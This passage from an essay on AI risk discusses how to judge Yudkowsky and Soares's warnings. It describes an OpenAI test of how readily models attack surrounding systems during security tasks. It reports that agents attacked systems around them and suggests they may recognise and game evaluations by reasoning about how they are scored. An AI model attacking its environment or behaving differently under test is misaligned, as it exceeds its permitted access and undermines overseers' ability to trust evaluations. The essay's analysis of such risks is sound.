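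The evidence so far may also be misleading, because brittle machines have been failing for decades, while no machine could have carried out anything like the Hugging Face attack until recently. A long list of accidents from weak machines is therefore poor evidence that capable ones are safer. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the final stage, nobody would survive to record it, so their view has to be judged by milder signs that come earlier.

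OpenAI could already check for one such sign. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it while working on these same security tasks. The attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If OpenAI ran the test on each new model, with and without those protections, it could see whether the problem gets better or worse as models become more capable. A falling rate would encourage anyone who hopes to train the behaviour away. But the agents in July spent days reasoning about how they would be scored, so a low rate might only mean that a newer model had recognised the test.
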